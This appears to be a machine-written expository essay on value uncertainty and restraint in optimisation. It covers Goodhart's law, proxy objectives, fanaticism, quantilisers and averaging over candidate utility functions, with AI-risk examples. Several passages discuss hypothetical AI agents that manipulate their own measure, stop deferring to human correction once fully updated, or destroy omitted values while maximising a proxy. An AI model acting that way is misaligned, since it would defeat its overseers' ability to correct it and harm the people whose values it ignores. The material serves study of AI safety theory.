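# Uncertainty about one's own utility function as a restraint on single-minded maximisation

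## Single-minded maximisation and doubt about one's own values

Value uncertainty is an agent's uncertainty about which goals it ought to act on. An agent is anything that chooses between acts, such as a person, a government, a company or a machine. Philosophers, decision theorists and AI safety researchers have argued that this uncertainty calls for restraint. They say an agent with great power should not maximise a single clearly stated objective, because it cannot be sure that the objective captures what matters, and may not even be able to say how unsure it is. Critics reply that restraint in the face of doubt is a preference people happen to have, and that a different kind of agent could lack it without making any mistake. Both sides use terms from decision theory, some of which have more than one meaning.

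### Utility, expected utility and proxies

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that a higher number means the agent prefers that outcome. The numbers need not measure pleasure, money or moral goodness. Where an act may lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, each weighted by its probability. For an act A with two possible outcomes,

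EU(A) = p₁ × U(O₁) + p₂ × U(O₂).

To maximise expected utility is to choose the act for which this figure is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the calculation with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a complete cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would do John more good. If better evidence raised the probability that B is the cure above 95 percent, she ought to prescribe B instead.

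Maximising is therefore not reckless in itself. Jill is cautious because she assigns John's death a value of −100. Suppose instead that her clinic judges doctors by something easy to count, such as how many patients return with the same complaint. Some patients on drug A will return because it does not cure them. Nobody on drug B or C will, because those patients either recover or die. A doctor who cared only about minimising return visits would prescribe B or C.

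The count of return visits is a legible objective, meaning a goal stated clearly enough to measure and optimise directly. It is also a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people really want and matches it only in part. The match may be good for ordinary treatments, since patients who are well tend to stay away, but for unusual options the count no longer reflects the patient's health.

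A single-minded maximiser is an agent that pushes one fixed objective as high as it can, whatever else is lost. This description is narrower than "maximises expected utility". Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. That function may give weight to John's life, his comfort, his wishes and the price of the drug. The theorem doesn't require the function to be simple, or to be something the agent could write down.

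### Two senses of "fanatical"

The stock example of a single-minded maximiser comes from writing on AI risk. A company sets a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch the machine off or use the metal for something else, so it gets rid of them and turns the planet into paperclips. Some writers call such a machine a fanatical maximiser, but some of them don't expect one to exist, because trial-and-error training might weed it out early.

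In decision theory, "fanaticism" instead means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff decide what to do. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) introduces it with a choice called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first will spend it on bednets against malaria and will certainly save one life. The second will spend it on speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. If the donor adds up the value of all lives and weights the total by probability, the research comes out as the better choice, even at odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

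Wilkinson formally defines fanaticism using only finite values. It is the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough to make a gamble (V with probability ε, otherwise nothing) better than v for certain. If v is one life saved and ε is one in a billion, an agent that counts every life equally and maximises expected value will prefer the gamble once V exceeds a billion lives.

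The two senses often go together, but they need not. A machine whose utility for n paperclips is n / (n + 1,000,000) is single-minded, because it cares only about paperclips. Yet its utility never reaches 1, and a guaranteed million paperclips already gives it 0.5. It would therefore not give up that guarantee for a gamble that has less than an even chance of winning and yields nothing otherwise, however large the prize. A philanthropist who cares about health, knowledge, friendship and beauty, and adds up the amounts without any upper limit, is not single-minded, but she would still give up the bednets for a small enough chance of a large enough prize. It is clearer to use "fanaticism" for the attitude to small probabilities and "single-minded" for devotion to one objective.

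### Doubt that evidence could settle, and doubt that it could not

An agent can be unsure what its own utility function is. Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, imagines a person who writes down a utility function, seals it in an envelope and tells a machine to maximise whatever is written there. The machine guesses that the function probably involves paperclips and makes some. It stops when the person tells it that the guess is wrong, and makes staples when told that the function is about staples. A machine with paperclips as its fixed goal would resist the same correction, because switching to staples would mean fewer paperclips.

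The machine with the envelope defers to people, letting them stop or correct it, because it expects them to judge better. The proposal Alexander is explaining, from Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, works the same way, except that the hidden function is in a human brain and the machine infers it from what the human does. An obvious worry, which researchers call the problem of fully updated deference, is that once an agent has learned all it can about its target, it has no further reason to defer.

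The story works because there is a sheet of paper in the box, and Alexander doubts that people have anything equivalent. He spent a day writing and rewriting his article, and he wonders whether this means his "revealed preference" is for deleting text and cursing at the keyboard. His goals change over time, and sometimes he wants a thing but not its consequences. If people in general are like this, an agent could observe everything a person ever does and still have to choose between several ways of turning those observations into a utility function.

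The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Moral uncertainty* that uncertainty about values must be resolvable by some conceivable observation if it is to function as uncertainty at all. In his first example, which meets this condition, an agent values a piece of cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study political history, although it will never be absolutely sure of the answer.

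His second example fails the condition. The right utility function depends on a fair quantum coin, which someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. Suppose heads meant that each paperclip is worth one unit of utility, and tails meant that each staple is. No evidence will move the agent's probabilities away from one half, so the expected utility of any act is half the number of paperclips plus half the number of staples. That sum is itself a fixed utility function, and the agent will behave exactly as if it had been certain of it all along.

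Moral doubt is harder to classify. Someone may be torn between the view that the right act is whatever produces the most welfare and the view that killing an innocent person is always wrong. No experiment will settle the question, though a good argument might change her mind. Philosophers disagree about whether such an argument would lead her to discover a fact or only to adopt a new attitude.

### Doubt with and without probabilities

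The destroyed coin at least comes with a probability. An agent has quantified uncertainty when it can express its doubt as one probability for each possibility. Uncertainty is unquantifiable when no single set of probabilities is justified. This is also called deep uncertainty or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. Many theorists suspected that the distinction made no difference to behaviour, since a person who has to bet must act as though she had some probability in mind.

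Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a test. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random, and each of four bets pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
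| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV. Ellsberg reported that they very often prefer I to II and IV to III, which means they take the bet with known odds in each pair.

No probabilities are consistent with both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, someone who maximises expected utility and prefers bet I to bet II must think r is greater than b. If she also prefers bet IV to bet III, she must think b + y is greater than r + y, and so b is greater than r. The contradiction does not depend on how much she likes money, since every bet has the same prize. Her choices show ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting where the probabilities are unknown, beyond a dislike of risk.

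Ellsberg ran no controlled experiment to find out how common this pattern is. He put the bets to colleagues and asked them to think again once they saw the conflict with the standard axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms, or said they would. Others, including Leonard Savage, who had formulated the axioms, violated them and on reflection wanted to keep doing so. Later experiments have found the pattern in many subjects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), although some suggest that it is rarer than people used to think. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer another explanation, that people faced with an unknown urn may suspect that whoever is offering the bet has an advantage over them, a suspicion that ordinary probabilities can represent. Whether or not this explains the pattern, an agent can be uncertain in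 a way that no single set of probabilities describes.

A set of probabilities, one for each possible mixture of black and yellow, can represent this state of mind. Bet II is then worth anywhere from $0 to about $67 on average, and bet I is worth about $33, so the agent can't tell which is worth more. It may respond with incomplete preferences, which means that it neither ranks some pairs of options nor regards them as equally good. If two options are equally good, adding a dollar to one settles the choice, but an agent that can't rank them may still be unable to do so after the dollar is added. Other agents follow a special rule for unknown probabilities, such as maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst case is best.

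Ellsberg was writing about facts, and applying his idea to values takes a further step. The doubt in his puzzle comes without probabilities, but anyone could end it by emptying the urn. No observation could end the doubt about the destroyed coin, though that doubt does come with probabilities. An agent's doubt about its own values might be worse than both, because the agent might have no probabilities and no observation that could supply them. It might also be unable to list the possibilities. Ellsberg's subjects knew that the ball would be red, black or yellow, but an agent may never have thought of the consideration that should have stopped it.

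### The argument and the objection

The case for restraint combines these ideas into an argument with four premises. Its parts come from different writers, and no single author endorses all of it.

1. Any legible objective is a proxy. Whatever goal an agent can state clearly enough to optimise will leave out something that matters, as the count of return visits left out the patient's death.
2. More power widens the damage from the mismatch. A weak agent has few ways of raising the proxy at the expense of everything else, and a strong one has many.
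3. The agent cannot put probabilities on the alternatives. It does not know how likely it is that some other utility function is the right one, so it cannot average over the candidates and maximise the result.
4. An agent in this position should not push one objective to its maximum.

Doubts like Alexander's about whether people have utility functions at all support premise 1. Premise 2 is a familiar theme in writing on AI risk, and the paperclip machine is its extreme case. Premise 3 extends Knight's distinction from facts to values. These three premises describe the agent's situation, and only premise 4 is about how the agent should act in it.

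The objection is to premise 4. Restraint when in doubt is itself a preference, which many humans have but other minds may lack. A mind without it could agree about the proxies, the power and the missing probabilities and still maximise.

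## Why great power makes a slightly wrong objective dangerous

The second premise of the argument for restraint is that a mismatch between a proxy and what matters does more damage when the agent has more power. A doctor who minimises return visits can do only as much harm as the drugs in her cupboard allow. A health minister with the same target could close clinics, charge for second appointments or change the definition of a return visit.

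Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Under either version, extra effort put into a bad measure could do harm or merely go to waste, depending on what is wrong with the measure. It may be a noisy reading of the right thing, or it may leave something out.

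### Noisy measures and wide searches

Suppose an agent scores every plan it can think of, and each score is the plan's true value plus an error. Suppose also that values and errors are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of a high score is then error, so a plan that scores m has an expected true value of m/2.

A powerful agent searches more widely than a weak one. It can think of more plans, evaluate them faster and carry out plans for which others lack the means. The premise therefore predicts that the winning plan gets worse as the number of plans grows. With normal errors it gets better:

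| Plans searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value among the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The agent always gets half the value its score indicates, but this is about 71 percent of what it would have got by using a perfect measure. The agent that searches a million plans does nearly twice as well as the one that searches a hundred.

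Very large errors are unusually rare when errors follow a normal distribution. Some quantities, such as movements in financial markets, have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than a normal distribution would predict. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. The largest error will be around 10 among 100 plans and around 1,000 among a million, while the best true value among a million plans is still only about 5. The plan with the highest score is then almost always the one with the largest error, and on average it is barely better than a plan picked at random.

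Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain the difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. A normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1 percent chance of being above five. If value and error are both normal, a very high total of the two therefore most likely combines a fair amount of each. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high total most likely comes from an ordinary plan with one enormous error.

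*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for an agent that picks at random among the plans scoring above some threshold, assuming that a plan's true value and the error in its score are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value falls back to that of a plan chosen without regard to score. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

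In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give rough figures for how selective an agent can safely be when its measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the true goal across all plans. If the errors are normally distributed, their formula implies that the score remains informative until the agent is picking something like the best plan in 50 billion. If the errors follow a power law, as in the 1/x² example, they suggest going no further than the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would then require a correlation of 0.99995. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) builds on this work to argue for a limit on how hard general-purpose AI systems should optimise.

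A wider search can destroy the benefit of searching, but only with some kinds of error. Even then, the loss is only relative to stopping sooner. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's essay objected that "catastrophic" was the wrong word for an outcome no worse than not optimising at all. Part of the reply was that the baseline changes with power. A weak agent carrying out a random plan does little, but a superintelligent machine doing the same might leave the world irreversibly in a random state.

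As another reader pointed out, the assumption that errors are independent of value is also doubtful. Smiling faces are normally a good sign of happy people, but they would be no evidence of happiness in a world with far more lifelike models of faces than actual people, and this failure doesn't resemble random noise. Making the measure more accurate where it matters most doesn't always help either. The discussion of the essay includes a case in which scores are noisy for middling plans, with true values between −1 and 1, and exact for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling plans with large errors, because large overestimates are less rare than outstanding plans. However hard the agent selects, it can expect a true value of no more than about 1, although the errors are light-tailed and nowhere larger than in a comparable case where value grows without limit.

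Results without the independence assumption are mixed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have light tails, but they give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which over-optimisation occurs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error averages zero for every plan but has the heaviest tail for the most harmful ones. The highest scores therefore go to very harmful plans with large positive errors, and expected true value falls without limit as selection tightens.

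A capable agent may also produce such errors deliberately. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest is selection among noisy scores. A correlation may also break down outside the range in which people observed it, or it may never have been causal, as when longer answers tend to be better although adding words doesn't improve them. Finally, an agent may manipulate the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured over-optimisation in language models, warns against extrapolating its results to systems capable of manipulation.

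### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can be free of noise and still omit things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the world as a list of L attributes. A person's utility U rises with each attribute, but so does the cost C of reaching that state of the world, and only states within a fixed budget are feasible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

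Their motivating example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system diverts users' attention from what the proxy omits.

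The first theorem is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, which would free some of the budget without affecting the proxy. It could then raise the proxy by spending the freed budget on an attribute the proxy includes, so the process would not yet have settled.

Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example small enough to calculate. Only happiness x and beauty y matter, true utility is x + y, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be no more than 20, so each extra unit of either costs more than the last. The best feasible state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. Now let a machine maximise happiness alone, starting from 3 units of each. Where it ends depends on how far it can push beauty down:

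| Floor on beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | True utility (6 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

If the floor is lowered from 0 to −10, the machine gains 0.07 units of happiness and the person loses 10 units of beauty. Lowering it further, from −10 to −100, adds less than a thousandth of a unit of happiness, but an agent that maximises only happiness will still do it.

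A more powerful agent can push past more of these floors, so it can destroy beauty where a weaker agent might only neglect it. In ordinary life, other people enforce many of the floors. For example, an employer who cuts wages too far loses staff or breaks the law. An agent that could override everyone else would face only the floors set by physics.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises the lower rows of the table. For any level of utility, however bad, maximising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when a mathematical condition called compactness is met, which here means roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction either exceeds the available resources or is bad.

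Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if floors are low. If the machine in his example starts from 2 units of each, with the floor at 0, it raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although maximising a proxy can do damage in those cases too. He proposes replacing it with Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state in which it sits at the floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than they are today. A university department that counts publications might gain something by letting the significance of each paper slip a little, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance.

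Actual Balance is plausible for most things people value and cannot measure, but it describes where the process ends, not how soon things go wrong. The model also fixes the budget in advance. Both attributes can rise until the budget runs out, so one reader of Thomas and Kwa's essay overstated the point in objecting that a fixed budget makes gains without sacrifice impossible. Still, the model does not cover a machine that invents ways to produce everything with fewer resources. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper in 2020, but its reviewers questioned whether the results apply to real systems. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that the literature on Goodhart's law, including their paper, does not directly address which models would be informative about human extinction.

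### How sure a maximiser would have to be

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in his 2022 essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* that maximising something means putting it ahead of everything else. He thinks this is a bad idea for anyone who isn't very sure of having picked the right thing. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has, but its members are not sure what the good is, because they disagree about it and nobody can define or measure it reliably.

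He thought the movement had nevertheless mostly stayed out of trouble, though he was writing two months before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among the movement's best-known donors. He credited the moderation of the movement's members rather than its doctrine. People who say they want to do the most good also keep promises, look after their families and listen to critics, whether or not the theory tells them to. An agent built to follow the doctrine alone would lack these habits.

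Neth's example can show how confident an agent must be that beauty is worthless before it should maximise happiness. Suppose the agent must choose between maximising happiness and the balanced state with 3.32 units of each. It knows that happiness matters but is unsure whether beauty does. With the floor on beauty at 0, maximising happiness has the higher expected utility only if the agent is at least 72 percent confident that beauty is worthless. At a floor of −10 it needs 92 percent, and at −100 it needs 99 percent. The threshold rises because maximising happiness never gains more than about one unit of happiness over the balanced state, while the loss if beauty does matter grows with the agent's power.

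Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the more sweeping claim that value is fragile, so a future that lost a single dimension of what humans care about could lose nearly all its worth. People without boredom might replay one perfect experience forever, and people who didn't care about reality might spend their lives in simulations. If consciousness were lost, nobody would be left to benefit from anything.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this claim in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The closest he finds to a formal argument for it is that a slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one across familiar situations, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, where the agreement breaks down. We should then expect the outcome that ranks highest by the wrong function to be only as valuable as a random point in that space, and a random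 arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, since someone would still have to show when and why the agreement fails. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular kinds of "slightly different".

Carlsmith's main point is that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of an ideal experience, or a life in a simulation, and by Yudkowsky's standard their values would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, get on well with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Humans' values may converge if they reflect for long enough, but Carlsmith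 regards this as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person should trust nobody else with power, not even a later version of herself.

He doesn't accept that conclusion, and he expects many humans would do much better with the future than a paperclip machine. He questions the assumption that one agent will take control of everything and then optimise as hard as it can. People with different values live together partly because none of them can do this. One reader of the essay argued that if sharing the world with powerful agents whose values differ from one's own were always bad, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which is hard to believe. The danger seems to require both a mismatch in values and a large imbalance of power, and Carlsmith warns that having several powerful agents instead of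 one should not reassure us if none of them cares about people.

### When a close proxy is good enough

Stuart Russell, in an exchange with Yudkowsky, has suggested that a machine whose model of human preferences was 99.9 percent accurate could still leave people better off than their own unaided efforts would. People also pursue imperfect proxies, and with less skill.

Whether an objective that is 99.9 percent right is good enough depends on where the error lies. If the machine's objective in Neth's example includes both happiness and beauty but counts happiness double, it will choose 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, for a true utility of 6.47 against the ideal 6.64. This 100 percent error in one weight reduces the person's utility by less than 3 percent. Omitting beauty reduces it by more than a third if beauty can fall no lower than 0, and the loss grows without limit as that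 floor drops. A machine with every weight right to within a tenth of a percent would therefore serve her very well, but one whose objective included only 999 of the thousand things she cares about might not, if it could push the last one down indefinitely.

The double weight does so little harm because each extra unit of happiness is harder to produce than the last. Without that increasing difficulty, a small error of weight can be ruinous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward M for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. To reach the goal, it passes through an intermediate state that is useful only as a means. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives this intermediate state a reward of M/20 per step. If each success takes a thousand steps, pursuing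 the real goal earns an average of M/1,000 per step, while staying at the intermediate state earns fifty times that. The maximiser therefore stays there permanently instead of going on to the goal.

The problem would be easier if human values could be fully satisfied. Suppose the person in Neth's example wants two and a half units of happiness and two and a half of beauty, and has no use for more. Then the allocation chosen by the machine that counts happiness double satisfies her fully, as would many others. Carlsmith suggests that human values might saturate like this, and asks whether designers could make an AI's values saturate too. A machine whose objective was fully met by two and a half units of happiness could reach it with less than a third of the budget. It would have no reason to destroy beauty, although it would have no reason to protect it either.

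To leave the metal alone, a paperclip machine would have to reach a point where more paperclips add nothing to its utility. An upper limit on utility does not guarantee this, because each further paperclip can still add a little. If nothing else counts, that small gain is enough reason to take the metal.

### Restraint without doubt about values

If maximisation is the danger, designers might build agents that don't maximise, whether or not those agents are uncertain about their values. The oldest proposal of this kind is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. For example, a satisficing agent told to make a thousand paperclips can stop once it has made them.

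However, the rule permits every act that clears the threshold, including the one a maximiser would choose. An agent that also wants to be as certain as possible that it has cleared the threshold could keep gathering resources and recounting its paperclips. An agent that picks at random among the acceptable acts fits the threshold model that Kwa and colleagues analysed, as they note. In that model, a high threshold with heavy-tailed errors brings no true gain, so the rule's safety depends on keeping the threshold modest.

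Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) closes part of this gap. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution P, which gives the probability that, say, an ordinary person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility according to its proxy, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to P. With q = 0.01, it samples from the top 1% of what that person might do, as scored by the proxy.

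A bound on the harm follows directly. The definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that an action that had probability P(x) in the base distribution now has probability P(x)/q if it is safely inside the top fraction, and zero if it is outside. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(x) be the harm done by action x, where harm is never negative. Then

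expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary action.

For q = 0.01 the factor is 100, so if an ordinary action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 10,000. The bound holds for every possible c, so nobody needs to know which actions are harmful or why. This makes the method attractive when an agent cannot list what it may have overlooked. A maximiser has no such bound, because it may be certain to choose an action that ordinary people almost never take.

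The quantiliser still gains from its proxy. With standard normal values and errors, choosing at random from the top 1 percent of actions yields an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 0 for an ordinary action. It gives up the further gains from a wider search in exchange for protection if the errors turn out to have heavy tails.

The safety of quantilising depends heavily on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* explains that the designer needs a source of actions already known to have low expected harm, which may not exist for tasks no human has done. If people rarely cause disasters only because they lack the means, their habits may be a poor guide once someone has the means. The bound on expected harm also weakens with repetition. An agent that quantilises three choices in a row at q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence of three actions up to a million times as likely as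 it is under the base distribution, unless it treats the whole sequence as a single choice. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a related agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

Making agents optimise less strongly also reduces their performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that this safeguard is unlikely to justify the loss, because it restricts planning everywhere, including where the proxy is sound. This criticism applies to quantilisers, which limit optimisation just as much when the objective is right as when it is wrong.

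Another remedy is to correct the proxy as things change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can secure steady improvement by repeatedly updating the proxy to target the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use. This requires the machine to waste no resources and to change the world slowly enough for her to react. If she instead assumes the worst about its behaviour, her best option is to switch it off at once, which gains her nothing. Neth objects that she would have to measure the same things she found too difficult to measure when she chose to use a proxy. He prefers the cruder rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. That rule requires people to notice the decline in time and the machine to let them stop it.

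None of these methods requires the agent to be uncertain about its values. The designer sets q at 0.01 because the proxy may be wrong. A maximiser that was certain of its objective would have no reason to adopt this limit. In the example with normal errors, the limit would lower its score from 6.9, the best among a million plans, to an average of about 3.8. An agent that shared the designer's doubt might have its own reason to hold back, if the doubt changes which act has the highest expected utility.

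## What averaging over possible utility functions changes

An agent that doubts its objective can treat the doubt like any other uncertainty, by giving each candidate utility function a probability and averaging over them. Suppose it thinks U₁ is the right function with probability p₁ and U₂ with probability p₂, and that an act a leads to each outcome o with probability P(o | a). If the act has no bearing on which function is right, its expected utility is

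EU(a) = p₁ × Σ P(o | a) U₁(o) + p₂ × Σ P(o | a) U₂(o),

where Σ means a sum over all outcomes. Grouping the terms for each outcome gives

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) V(o), where V(o) = p₁U₁(o) + p₂U₂(o).

The average, V, assigns every outcome a number, so it is also a utility function. The uncertain agent ranks acts as an agent certain of V would, and it maximises V. The same is true with a thousand candidate functions, provided their utilities share a common scale. Establishing that scale is a separate difficulty.

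Sometimes V hardly differs from one of the candidates. Suppose the agent is 51 percent confident that each paperclip is worth 1 and 49 percent confident that it is worth −1. Then V is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 per paperclip, and the agent makes as many paperclips as it would if it were certain that each one is worth 1.

*Intuitive supergoal uncertainty*, an essay on doubt about one's most basic goals, concludes that such doubt requires a set of weights over possible goals and some mechanism that can shift those weights. Without the mechanism, as in Yudkowsky's example of the destroyed coin, the agent has a single goal, which is the weighted sum.

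### Dividing a hundred units of metal

Suppose an agent has 100 units of metal to divide between paperclips and staples. It gives probability 0.6 to the view that only paperclips matter and 0.4 to the view that only staples do. If it uses x units for paperclips and each unit counts equally, then

V = 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x,

which is highest at x = 100. The agent makes no staples, although it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that staples are all that matters. It would do the same at 50.1 percent.

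Now suppose that utility is the square root of the amount, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The agent maximises 0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x). At the best division, moving a little metal from one use to the other makes no difference, which requires

0.6 / (2√x) = 0.4 / (2√(100 − x)).

The ratio of paperclips to staples is therefore (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so the agent uses about 69 units for paperclips and 31 for staples.

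| Paperclips / staples | V, if utility is linear | V, if utility is a square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 60 | 6.00 |
| 69 / 31 | 54 | 7.21 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| 0 / 100 | 40 | 4.00 |

The probabilities are the same in both columns, so the hedging comes from diminishing returns. The agent hedges more when returns diminish faster. If utility is the amount raised to the power 0.9, which is almost linear, the split is about 98 to 2. If utility is the logarithm of the amount, it is 60 to 40.

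Hedging doesn't require doubt either. An agent that is certain it values both goods, with the utility function 0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x), will make the same 69 to 31 split. The hedging agent and the one that makes only paperclips both use all the metal. Someone's preference for leaving 20 units in the ground has no effect unless V includes it.

### When optimising the average does little harm

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has defended agents that put all their effort into the more likely goal. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot on a row of squares. One candidate utility function gives it a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives it a point for each turn on the right. The robot is 50.1 percent confident in the first function, so it goes to the left square and stays there forever.

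Armstrong defends this choice by asking what an agent that cared only about the right square would have recommended before it knew the probabilities. If both squares had the same chance of being the likelier one, the agent would have told the robot to pick the likelier square and stay there. That policy gives the agent an even chance of getting every turn, whereas a robot that moved back and forth would waste turns in between. The agent would call the policy unfair only after learning that the left square was likelier.

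Armstrong thinks people still fear such results because they know things about their own values that the robot's two functions leave out, such as diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Armstrong shows that even mildly diminishing returns make the robot visit both squares. If the nth extra turn on a square is worth 1/(log n + 1), and the robot discounts the future, it will visit both infinitely often at any odds. The wait may still be long, though. At odds of 99 to 1, with natural logarithms, the formula implies that the robot will stay on the likelier square for more than 10⁴² turns before leaving it.

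The available options also matter. Suppose the robot can reach a third square worth 0.7 by the left function and 0.5 by the right one. At nearly even odds, its average is 0.60, which beats 0.501, so the robot compromises even though returns are linear. If the third square is instead worth 1.5 by the more likely function and −0.1 by the less likely one, its average is 0.70. The robot will go there, even though this is worse than doing nothing by the less likely function.

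One reader of *When Goodharting is optimal* explained this using the shape of the curve of best achievable combinations of the two utilities. If the curve bulges outwards, an agent goes to an extreme only when it is very confident, whereas moderate confidence is enough if the curve is straight or bends inwards. In the example with the metal, linear utilities give a straight line and square roots give a quarter circle.

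Averaging can protect strongly when the trade-off curve bulges outwards. In Neth's example, a machine that maximised only happiness x pushed beauty y down to a floor of −100. If the machine instead gives a 1 percent probability to the view that beauty matters as much as happiness, it maximises x + 0.01y within the same budget and stops at about 4.31 units of happiness and −2.34 of beauty. If beauty does matter that much, true utility is 1.97, down from 6 at the start but far above the −95.68 from maximising happiness alone. Gaining the last few thousandths of a unit of happiness would destroy so much beauty that even a 1 percent probability that beauty matters is enough to prevent it.

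### What the average leaves out

Armstrong sets out conditions for not unduly fearing the effects of optimising a proxy. The agent must average over the candidate utility functions instead of maximising the most likely one, the candidates must be on comparable scales, and any diminishing returns must be built in. The ideal function must also be among the candidates, without an unfairly low probability. He considers this last condition the hardest to guarantee, because methods that favour simple hypotheses will give simple proxies more probability than a complicated ideal function.

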